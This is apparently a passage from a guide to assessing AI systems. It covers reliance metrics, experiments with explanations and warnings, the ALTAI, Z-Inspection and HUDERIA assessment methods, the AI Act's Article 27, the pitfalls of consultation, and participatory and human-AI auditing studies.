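Bashir and colleagues used this definition in a mathematical model of repeated interactions between users and developers. When a user adopts its product, a developer earns *b*, minus either the cost *c* of making the product safe or the penalty *v* for selling an unsafe one. If users never check whether products are safe, the unsafe product is more profitable whenever *v* is smaller than *c*. If users check and leave after the first bad round, the unsafe developer earns *b* − *v* only once instead of every round. Safe and widely used AI emerged in the model when penalties exceeded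 the extra cost of safety and it was still practical for users to check at least occasionally. The result concerns simulated users, but it is a reason to doubt that an assessor should want trust to be as high as possible.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An assessor can express both as probabilities, where the vertical bar stands for "given that":

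- over-reliance = P(follow | system wrong)
- under-reliance = P(reject | system right)

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a system that is right in 80 of them.

| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| System wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The user accepted 12 of the system's 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 60 per cent, and rejected 8 of its 80 correct answers, so under-reliance is 10 per cent. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the user got 72 + 8 = 80 decisions right. The system would also have got 80 right by itself, because the user corrected as many answers as they wrongly overruled.

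The joint accuracy is *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*), where *p* is the system's accuracy, *O* is over-reliance and *U* is under-reliance. The same habits would do more damage with a better system. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, this user would be right only 87.5 per cent of the time, because the user would have few mistakes to correct and could overrule many correct answers.

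Counting how often users agree with a system does not show these differences. The user in the example agreed 84 times. A second user who followed all 80 right answers and four wrong ones would also agree 84 times, but would get 96 decisions right. A third who followed 64 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would agree just as often and get only 64 right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) objects to agreement as a measure for this reason, and recommends assessing separately whether people's reliance was correct.

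Over-reliance on a good system is hard to estimate because the system makes few mistakes. Even with the 20 wrong answers in the example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 60 per cent figure runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. Researchers can get around this by planting errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced participants' final work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of this kind with 77 participants, in which those who over-relied most tended to paste in whole paragraphs and skip the step of understanding the task. An agency could look for such habits in its logs before it knows which answers were wrong. If researchers plant too many errors, though, participants may notice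 and become more careful than they would be at work.

A user who agrees with an AI system may have reached the same answer independently. To check whether the system influenced the user, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the system's, then ask again. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 decisions, made by 27 participants, in which the first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 81.8 per cent of cases when they had the lowest confidence in their own, and in 35.9 per cent when they had the highest. Switching less when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI.

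### Experiments with explanations, sources and warnings

To reduce over-reliance, a developer might add an explanation or links to sources to each answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both with 308 US adults. Each answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI assistant gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The researchers had prepared the explanations with GPT-4o, asking it to justify the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

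| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Participants shown only sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants did better when they saw one of these. The explanation about Brazil, for example, answered "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, the first about half of the second.

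People shown a bare answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so many participants would have leaned towards the wrong answer without any help. Some of the agreement counted as over-reliance in the table is therefore likely to be coincidence, which makes the comparison between displays more useful than the absolute rates.

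The best display also depends on how often the system is right. If it were right half the time, these rates would give a joint accuracy of 52.6 per cent with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with sources and explanations. If it were right 80 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 65.1 and 68.5 per cent, so adding explanations would help. Both figures are well below the 80 per cent that the system would achieve alone.

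Showing users how confident an AI is has also produced mixed results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty for each token (a word or part of a word) increased people's agreement with the AI without making them better at spotting errors. A coarser display, which the paper calls relation-level, led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have relied on the system's estimate of its uncertainty instead of checking the answers themselves.

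Warnings are easier to add than any of these displays. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one with 186 medical students, who each read three cases with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, students read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. A random subset also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 per cent of cases with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

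The title overstates the evidence. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The researchers also made every case ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily wrong. The trial therefore measured willingness to take advice rather than over-reliance. An assessor still shouldn't count a warning as a safeguard without testing it on cases with known answers.

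### Using trust data in an assessment

Assessors should include trust scores as evidence about users, but should never average them with performance figures into a single score. High trust in a poor system is a hazard, so a high trust score can make the overall assessment worse. People who have little trust in a good system may miss out on its benefits.

Measuring how trust changes is more informative than taking a single trust score. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that appropriate reliance depends on whether trust changes with evidence about performance and whether people's actions suit the risk of the task. For the screening tool, an assessor could use old claims with known outcomes, showing some case handlers the tool's real flags and others flags with extra errors. The handlers would record a decision before and after seeing each flag, then fill in a short trust questionnaire. If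 both groups trusted the tool equally, they would probably lack the cues to tell good flags from bad ones.

Low scores can also help an assessor find faults in the system. Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, had five experts spend two weeks with a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. The experts gave it 67.2 out of 100 for usability, close to the benchmark of 68. On an adapted version of the Trust Scale for the AI Context, they gave it 48.8 per cent, and 1.8 out of 5 for reliability. In a group discussion, the experts explained that the chatbot altered parts of a diagram they hadn't asked it to change and captured only part of a long description. A developer can verify and fix problems like these. The average score is much less informative, because it comes from five people in one organisation.

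Reliance rates don't apply to people who claim sickness benefit, because they don't decide whether to follow the tool's flags. A trust questionnaire could show that they distrust the tool, but the assessor would have to ask them why.

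## Assessment by checklist, expert panel and consultation

A claimant who distrusts the screening tool may have a good reason that no questionnaire covers, such as a letter that stopped her payments without explanation. An assessor has to find such reasons and decide how much they matter. Some organisations have their own staff make this judgement using a checklist. Others use a panel of outside experts or consult the people affected. Three European methods, ALTAI, Z-Inspection and HUDERIA, take these approaches. All are voluntary, but from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it.

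### ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list

The expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines released ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. It turns the group's seven requirements into questions that a developer or deployer can answer in a public web tool. One question is whether the organisation considered a way to include the widest possible range of stakeholders in the system's design. The tool then shows the score for each requirement on a radar chart and lists recommendations for the weaker areas.

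The organisation answers the checklist and judges its own answers. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that critics objected to this reliance on self-assessment and to the lack of any criterion for judging the result. An agency could answer yes to the question about stakeholders after meeting once with its own managers, and nobody would check the answer.

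Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026), from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, tried the list on a real product in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*. The product was a recommender on a website where people buy and sell used goods. It suggests products based on a person's browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics. The company that runs the site had bought the recommender ready-made and knew little about how it worked. The researchers didn't ask the vendor for its confidential documents, because most companies that buy AI have to assess it without them.

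They first mapped a buyer's path through the site, from search to delivery, to decide which part of the service to assess. Each then tried the questions on human agency and oversight, and they compared notes on what was unclear. After this practice round, each completed the whole list separately. Two senior employees of the company, one from management and one technical, completed a fourth assessment together.

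| Assessor | Transparency | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | 0 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | About 3 | About 3 for most requirements; about 1.5 for technical robustness and safety |
| Analyst 3 | About 3 | 3.5 to 4 for societal and environmental well-being; below 1 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| The company | About 4 | About 4 for privacy and data governance; 1 to 1.5 for everything else |

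The assessors agreed most closely on technical robustness, which they all scored low. Their transparency scores ranged from zero to about 4. The company's high score is surprising, because its senior staff couldn't answer several questions about the recommender's internals. They may have been thinking of what the site tells shoppers, which is also part of transparency.

Analyst 1's zero is just as hard to interpret. The tool has no "don't know" option, so assessors who lacked information had to guess. The zero could mean that the recommender is opaque, or only that the analyst had seen no evidence either way. A manager who averaged the four transparency scores would get about 2.5 and miss the most useful finding, that the assessors had different information or understood the question differently.

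Tokas and colleagues attribute the spread to gaps in information, ambiguous questions and differences in values, but their study can't separate these causes. Better vendor documentation would probably narrow the spread in robustness scores. It might help less with fairness, since people can know the same facts about a system and disagree about whether it treats its users fairly. The researchers conclude that the charts are useful for starting a discussion but should not count as objective measurements of trustworthiness.

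The recommendations were too general to act on without more work. One was to include a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, which is hard to apply to a list of second-hand goods. The tool also doesn't show which answers led to which recommendation, so the company couldn't easily tell what to fix first. Its employees called the checklist thorough but "very little useful" for judging the recommender, because many questions assumed they had developed the AI themselves.

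These scores come from four assessments of one product, so they could vary less elsewhere. Tokas and colleagues expect ALTAI to work best on systems with clear boundaries and serious uses, where the assessor has built the system or has full information from the supplier. The sickness-benefit tool has a serious enough use, but an agency that bought it would have the same trouble with missing documents.

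Nobody in the study represented the site's buyers or sellers. The researchers recommend including end users where possible, along with developers, operators and experts in the field, and having assessors record how confident they are in each answer. An agency could do this on paper by having several people complete the list separately before they meet. If their scores differ because facts are missing, the agency would know which documents to request from the vendor.

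### Z-Inspection in Friesland

Z-Inspection replaces the single assessor with a team of outside experts who work alongside the system's owner. The computer scientist Roberto Zicari and others developed it in 2019. According to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a description on an EU website for public administrations, the Z-Inspection network now has more than 100 experts in 40 countries.

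An inspection has three phases. During set-up, the team checks for conflicts of interest, decides what expertise it needs and agrees on what to assess. In the assess phase, it writes sociotechnical scenarios, which describe who would use the system, for what purpose and under what conditions. The experts use these scenarios to look for problems and ask for evidence behind each claim about the system. They describe each problem in their own words and then agree which of the EU's ethical principles and requirements it falls under. In the resolve phase, they propose remedies and trade-offs to the system's owner.

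*Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault et al., 2024) reports an inspection that ran from May 2022 to January 2023 in the Dutch province of Friesland. The province has to monitor biodiversity in its nature reserves, but ecologists survey the heathland by hand only every ten to twelve years. Nitrogen pollution helps grass overgrow the heather, so the province commissioned a company to build a model that tracks two grass species in satellite images by estimating how much of each ten-metre square they cover.

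The panel split into a technical group, an ecological group and a group on ethics and fundamental rights. The company that built the model answered the panel's questions but was kept off the panel because it had an interest in the result. The groups shared their findings as they worked. When the ethics group asked whether the images invaded anyone's privacy, for example, the technical group could explain that each pixel covered ten metres by ten, too coarse to identify a person.

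The technical group found that the province hadn't decided how to use the model, so the group described two possibilities. In one, ecologists would continue the full survey every ten to twelve years, and the model would add detail and cover the years between surveys. In the other, ecologists would survey a small part of the land more often, and the model would use those surveys to map the rest.

The second use would require the model to work on land it had not been trained on, and nobody had shown that it could. The developers had trained it on areas picked by hand because they were near moorland, and had tested it on land close to those areas. The group recorded this as an issue and linked it to two of the EU's requirements. One was technical robustness and safety, because the maps might be unreliable elsewhere. The other was transparency, because users might think the maps were more accurate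 than they were.

To address each part of the problem, the panel recommended that the developers test the model on land outside the training areas and write a model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and where it may fail. The province introduced a model card, defined the measures for judging results, and started reporting how well the model performs on places and years outside its training data. Boonstra and colleagues list these changes but don't give the results of the new tests. When they wrote, policymakers were not using the system, partly because of the panel's concerns. Interoperable Europe lists the system as still in development.

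The panel was less careful in comparing the model with human surveyors. The ecological group concluded that the model had outperformed them. Leaders of the field team had estimated in conversation that the human maps were 60 to 70 per cent accurate, while the developer's report put the model's accuracy at 70 to 90 per cent. Interoperable Europe reports only the midpoints of these ranges, 80 per cent for the model and 65 per cent for the human maps.

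But the developers had scored the model by comparing it with the ecologists' maps. They counted a prediction as correct if the model and the map both put grass cover above 50 per cent, or both put it below. If the maps are wrong about a third of the time, agreement with them can't show that the model is more accurate. The technical group proposed a sounder test for the next survey. One ecologist would map the land without seeing the model's output, and another would check that output against the new map, the satellite images and the ground.

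The province's ecologists were reluctant to use the model. The ecological group put this down mostly to poor communication and a lack of technical understanding, and recommended training. But local ecologists had pointed out that the model missed some of the grass and ignored other species that show the state of the heath. Ecologists also questioned how far the spread of grass could be linked to nitrogen. The panel accepted much of this criticism, which training would not have addressed. The ethics group gave better advice when it recommended finding out more about why the ecologists were reluctant.

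Farmers had the most to lose, since the province might one day use the maps to restrict fertiliser or refuse permits. The ethics group considered their interests at length. It asked, for instance, why a policy should target farmers and not car drivers. It also recommended that the province not use the system for decisions about individuals, such as permits, given its current limitations. But the report's 24 authors come mostly from universities, government and the Z-Inspection network, and none is listed as representing farmers, so the experts had to work out for themselves what farmers would object to.

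A Z-Inspection panel also has no power over the system's owner. Boonstra and colleagues relied on the province to supply information and act on their advice, which it did, but another owner could withhold documents or ignore the report. The experts were unpaid volunteers, so they could give only limited time. The province concluded that the full process suits complex, high-risk systems and that a lighter assessment would be enough for others. That seems right, since inspecting this prototype took about nine months.

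### HUDERIA and its consultation steps

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has guidance for assessing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements: context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement (including a process for consulting affected people), a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Public bodies and companies can use all four or only some.

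In the risk analysis, the team describes the system and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors in the system's purpose and setting, in its design and in the arrangements for running it. The team gives each possible harm a first rating on four variables:

- scale, or how serious the harm would be
- scope, or how many people it would affect and for how long
- reversibility, or how far those people could return to their earlier situation
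- probability, or how likely the harm is

Suppose the benefits agency rates the harm of wrongly refusing a claim. The scale is high for a household without savings. If case handlers refused half of the wrongly flagged claims, as in the earlier example, the scope would be 245 people per 10,000 applications. Reversibility is mixed, because the agency can repay the money but can't undo an eviction. HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining these ratings, so two teams could rank the same harms differently, much as the ALTAI assessors did.

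The team also considers HUDERIA's "zero questions", such as whether AI suits the problem, whether an existing process would handle it better, and whether the system's effects would be fair across groups. At the end of the analysis, the team can skip the remaining steps if the system poses little risk, or abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights. If the risks are serious, the team may then consult the people affected.

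| Step in stakeholder engagement | What the team does | Possible use for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | Identifies affected groups, especially those with the most at risk or the least influence | Lists claimants with long-term illnesses and those who can't use online forms |
| Positionality reflection | Considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice | Realises that nobody on the team has ever claimed a benefit |
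| Engagement objectives | Decides why it is consulting | Wants to learn what a wrong flag costs a household |
| Engagement method | Chooses a format that suits people's needs and the resources available | Offers phone interviews and home visits |
| Implementation | Carries out the consultation and documents it | Records each concern and passes it to the impact assessment |

In the impact assessment, the team returns to its list of harms, adds any that the consultation revealed, and examines the four variables in more depth. Claimants might explain, for example, that even a week's delay means missing the rent, while the agency had perhaps rated such a delay as trivial because it would repay the full amount afterwards.

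The mitigation plan then sets out how the organisation will address harms, in order of preference: avoiding them, reducing them, restoring people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensating them. For the screening tool, the agency could avoid some harm by continuing to pay claimants while it investigates a flag. It could reduce the delay by checking flags within a day, reinstate wrongly refused benefits, and reimburse any late-rent charges. The plan also names who is responsible for each measure and provides for repeated review.

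A team can follow HUDERIA without consulting anyone, because the guidance lets the team decide whether to run the engagement process. A footnote describes the five steps as "illustrative" and leaves the details to the authorities or the project team. When the Council of Europe published this text in April 2026, it had not yet produced the detailed questions and examples for engagement, which it planned to adopt later that year.

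### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

Unlike HUDERIA, the AI Act is binding. Its Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The benefits agency would have to comply as a public body.

Under the version adopted in 2024, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page reproduces, the agency has to complete the assessment before it first uses the tool. It must describe:

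- the process in which it will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The agency also has to notify the authority that supervises the market. It has to name claimants as an affected group and describe the risks to them, but nothing on this list requires it to consult them.

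The Act encourages consultation only in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, deployers "could", where appropriate, involve stakeholders such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The same recital states that deployers "should" carry out the assessment, so the weaker verb looks deliberate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, so Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult affected people.

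The agency may have a somewhat stronger duty to consult under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, during which the organisation must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The agency therefore has considerable discretion to decide that consultation isn't appropriate.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the result as "greater allowances" for these assessments. The amendment was meant to ease the burden on deployers, so it is unlikely to have added a duty to consult.

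| | HUDERIA | Article 27, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; organisations choose whether to use it | Binding on the deployers it covers |
| Whether to use AI at all | The zero questions address this | Not among the required contents |
| Affected people | The team identifies them and may consult them | The deployer identifies them; the preamble encourages consultation |
| Response to harm | A plan that puts avoiding harm first | A description of measures for when harm occurs, including complaints |

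Article 27 also instructs the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop a questionnaire to simplify compliance. The questionnaire could repeat one of ALTAI's weaknesses, since deployers would again be answering questions about themselves. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) offers a fuller method that includes quantifying risks, and suggests that organisations could also use it for systems outside the article's scope.

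### Consultation after the decision

An organisation can also consult people to legitimise a decision it has already made. Suppose the agency signs a contract for the screening tool in March and invites claimants to a meeting in May. It asks them how to word the letter that tells people about a flag, then reports that claimants took part in the assessment. The letter may improve, but the claimants had no chance to object to the tool. A reader of the assessment could easily mistake their attendance for approval, so the evidence would be more misleading than if the agency had consulted nobody.

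The Friesland report shows how easily participation can turn into persuasion. Its ecological group recommended involving stakeholders "to avoid the impression" that an impersonal mathematical model was making decisions about their livelihoods. The group also hoped that better communication would help producers understand the damage they cause and regulate themselves. These may be reasonable aims for a province with a nitrogen problem, but they assume that the farmers are the ones who need to change their minds. Elsewhere, Boonstra and colleagues suggest asking whether those affected see the decision-makers, and the people they consult, as legitimate, which leaves open the possibility that the province is wrong.

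The simplest protection is to consult early. HUDERIA's zero questions help because they include whether to build or deploy the system at all. If the agency asks claimants these questions before it signs a contract, the claimants can argue for hiring more case handlers instead. HUDERIA also lets the team return to the questions when it draws up the mitigation plan, by which time it should know what the consultation found.

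An organisation can consult early and still invite only people likely to agree. HUDERIA asks teams to consider including those at greatest risk and with the least influence over the system, and to reflect on which viewpoints the team lacks. If teams recorded why they invited each person, a one-sided list would be easier to spot.

The people consulted also need enough information to disagree. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that regulators, worker representatives and affected communities should be able to test whether safeguards work in practice. Claimants who are told only the screening tool's overall accuracy, and not how many of its flags are wrong, will probably have few objections.

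Publishing the outcome of a consultation makes it harder to ignore what people said. HUDERIA's criteria for engagement include telling the public about the findings and the plan for dealing with them, and making a particular person or body responsible for follow-up. The agency could go further and publish every objection with its response, including its reasons for rejecting any. An outside panel could run the consultation, provided the agency didn't choose the panel's members or edit its report.

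None of these safeguards requires the organisation to change its plans, and an organisation that wants a consultation only for show can skip the voluntary ones. Amsterdam, for example, consulted its Participation Council about a welfare-fraud model, then ran a pilot despite the council's objections. Critics of consultation therefore want affected people to have some power over the decision, as Data & Society's definition of participation allows. A veto would make it much harder to hold a consultation just for show. However, the claimants who attend a meeting may not represent those who are too ill to come, and other members of the public have an interest in preventing fraud.

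Even without a veto, claimants can supply facts that the agency lacks, such as how often its records are out of date. An assessor can't conclude that a consultation was a sham just because the plan stayed the same, since the participants may have supported the plan. The dates of the contract and the consultation are better evidence. If the agency signed the contract before speaking to any claimants, the assessor should not count the consultation as support for the decision to buy the tool.

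## Audits carried out by users and affected communities

In a participatory audit, users or affected people help choose what to examine, look for failures themselves or judge the findings, whereas in a consultation the organisation usually chooses the questions. They don't need to know how the system works inside, because they can learn a lot by giving it different inputs and comparing the outputs.

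### Failures that experts missed

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a wide picture of a video call that showed him beside a Black colleague. Twitter's automatically cropped preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One put photographs of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

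*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses the case of Twitter's image-cropping software to show how ordinary users find problems that formal audits miss. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After users' examples drew publicity, the company promised to rely less on the model and give users more control over cropping. The users' informal tests gave Twitter good reason to investigate, though a few striking images can't show how often the software favoured lighter faces.

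Experts can miss a failure because they don't foresee how people will use a system, or because they lack the experience to recognise the harm. Shen and colleagues describe another case, in which a team spent months removing gender and racial biases from image-captioning software. The team learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

These cases don't show how often users succeed. The researchers began with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so they would have missed any failure that users overlooked or never publicised.

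### From a suspicion to a report

Most people who notice something odd about an AI system don't report it in a form that developers can use. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help people write usable reports. The researchers tested it with 45 students at a US university, who looked for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text prompts into images. Each student audited alone for 40 minutes and could then use a discussion forum for three weeks.

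| Step | What people do | What happened in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Enter prompts, with examples from expert audits for ideas | Students took over 12 minutes on average to submit a first report |
| Inspect | Look at the images, often from two prompts side by side | 74% of reports compared different prompts |
| Reflect | Consider whether the images could harm them or people they know | A student from Pakistan noticed that images of "Pakistani people" were of worse quality than those of "Indian people" |
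| Report | Fill in a structured form | Students submitted 164 reports |
| Discuss | Comment on one another's reports | 17 students posted 62 comments on 43 reports |
| Verify | Judge whether a report is clear and its reasoning makes sense | 84 online workers checked the reports; on average, about 80% could understand why the reporter saw harm |

The steps can repeat. A comment on the forum might give someone an idea for a new prompt, for example.

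Auditors use the form to describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the images would look if the developer fixed the problem. They tag the type of harm and the affected group. They can also highlight the relevant images and tick a box if the harm concerns their own identity or people they know. A developer would receive the completed form, the forum comments and the verifiers' answers. The suggested fix is useful even if the developer rejects it, because it often clarifies what the auditor objected to.

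Deng and colleagues showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry. All ten found the reports useful, though some wanted each harm rated for severity. The interviews covered how these evaluators might use the reports but not whether anyone fixed the model.

Some students found it hard to judge harm without knowing what an image was for. A picture of a "professional" might be harmless in a private joke but harmful in a recruitment brochure. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a later system for auditing language models in which users supply that context. They donate real conversations and explain what they were trying to do and whether it worked.

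Claimants can't send practice applications to a benefits agency the way anyone can type prompts into Stable Diffusion, so the agency would have to set up a test copy of the screening tool for them to audit. They could enter pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as whether the applicant's illness comes and goes, and see which ones the tool flags. They would probably think of details to test that the agency's own testers wouldn't.

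### What two workshops found

In late 2025, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues gave 21 people a working search engine to audit (*All Eyes on the Ranker*, 2026). The researchers recruited them through a university and paid each £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. The search engine covered a copy of Wikipedia and could rank articles either by matching keywords or with a neural model that takes account of meaning.

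Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with keyword matching and with a neural model. The researchers had scored the rankings with NDCG, a standard measure of how close the most relevant results are to the top. Keyword matching scored 0.09 and the neural model scored a perfect 1. Participants also found the neural model's results more sensible, but they noticed that the doctors were mostly European men.

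A relevance score can't reveal that imbalance, but a technical auditor could have found it by counting the men and women in the results. Rezk and colleagues also describe existing measures of fairness in search. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that technical audits can't detect such problems, but it shows how participants can help an auditor decide what to count.

In the third task, participants got filters, more information about each article, and a button that evened out the representation of different groups. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants wanted to know where the articles came from, and some wanted a way to report bad results.

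For the last task, the researchers tampered with the results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of one biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five. Participants initially accepted the results as genuine, although they knew they were auditing the system. They became suspicious only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

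Rezk and colleagues think that the neural model's earlier success had made participants less critical. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by showing the tampered results to people who hadn't used the model before. A technical test is more dependable for this kind of manipulation because a tester can insert the words automatically and measure how far each article moves.

Participants also named wider harms of search engines, including misinformation, political polarisation and the concentration of power in a few companies. The researchers sorted these concerns into a taxonomy. Nobody could have observed political polarisation during a short workshop, so an assessor should treat the taxonomy as a list of things to investigate. The fixed queries also limited the workshops, since few people would have had a personal reason to search for "famous doctor".

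Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, gave participants no system at all. They brought together 16 queer people at an AI conference and divided them into four groups, each with a description of a hypothetical system or practice:

- a mental health chatbot for queer youth
- a free chatbot that uses people's disclosures to target advertising
- software that removes sexually explicit images from social media
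- the work of labelling hateful content to train moderation software

The groups had 30 minutes to identify harms at each stage of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. They used a scheme first developed for online risks to children, which covers content, conduct, contact and contract (the terms on which people use a system). The group with the mental health chatbot worried that transcripts of past therapy could teach the chatbot to treat queer identities as an illness. It also recognised that using one might still be worth the risk for someone who couldn't safely see a therapist. The group with the image-removal software asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose standards the definition reflected.

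All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. This suggests that auditors should examine those decisions as well as the system's outputs. But the worksheet included direct questions about each stage, such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?", and the researchers accept that this may have led the groups to similar answers. Two of the scenarios, as the paper summarises them, also described harms in advance. The one about image-removal software described "documented disparities" affecting queer creators, and the one about labelling work described psychological harm and low pay.

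The participants in Pranav and colleagues' workshop all had technical backgrounds in AI, so their answers may differ from those of queer people who don't work in the field. Pranav and colleagues did not run a non-participatory audit of the same systems for comparison, and they acknowledge that the workshop therefore can't show that community auditing finds more than other methods. The workshop did produce reasonable concerns that someone could test on a real system.

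### Dividing the work between people and AI

People can test only a tiny share of the prompts that a generative system might receive. An AI model can write and send far more, but may not recognise when an answer is harmful in context. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tried to combine human and AI testing. One AI helper suggested messages that might make a shopping chatbot fail, another flagged possible failures in its replies, and a third drafted the report. A person chose which messages to send and made the final decisions about the findings.

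The researchers asked 71 students, most of whom had never tested an AI system in this way, to find as many failures as they could. Each student had 12 minutes with the helpers and 12 without. About half started with the helpers, so that practice wouldn't favour either method.

| | Without helpers | With helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
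| Types of attack tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Messages with a failure rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate is the share of messages that, in the student's own judgement, made the chatbot fail. The helpers may have improved the messages, or they may have persuaded students to count more replies as failures. The researchers suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the helpers. This would distinguish between the two explanations.

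Students seem to have deferred to the helpers. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. The helper that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 messages, and students chose the same category of failure for 264 of those. Yet they counted only 51 messages as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the flagged messages weren't successes by the students' own count. Some students complained that this helper flagged harmless replies. The study can't measure over-reliance because nobody had established the right answers, but an assessor shouldn't treat an unedited draft as a second opinion.

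The suggested messages also had mixed effects. They helped students who didn't know where to start, but six students said they had begun to imitate the suggestions or felt constrained by them. As a group, the students tried every type of attack even without the helpers, but each student tried more types with them, which matters most to an organisation with few auditors.

A fourth helper grouped the finished reports by type of attack, type of failure and product. Park and colleagues showed the result to four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most common failures, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy, fairness and breaches of policy.

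Besides a list of failures, the practitioners also wanted to know what the auditors had covered, because 10 failures in 12 attempts are more worrying than 10 in 1,000. They wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix to check that the fix had worked, which requires a record of the whole conversation and the system version. They also wanted to check the helpers, including whether the suggested attacks were up to date and varied enough. If the helper that flags failures changed between two audits, the number of failures flagged could fall even if the chatbot had not improved.

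### Who takes part in audits

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on system integration audits. These audits examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another, with other systems and with the people and organisations around them. Developers took part in 46.6 per cent of the audits and domain experts in 44.8 per cent. In 39.7 per cent of the documents, end users took a leading role, which surprised the reviewers.

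The review gives that last figure both for documents in which end users lead audits and for those in which they have any significant role, so either end users led every audit they joined or the review uses "lead" loosely. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, so the figure reflects what researchers recommend more than what organisations do. The review's searches ran up to November 2024, mostly in academic databases, and Davis and colleagues warn that it may under-represent community work.

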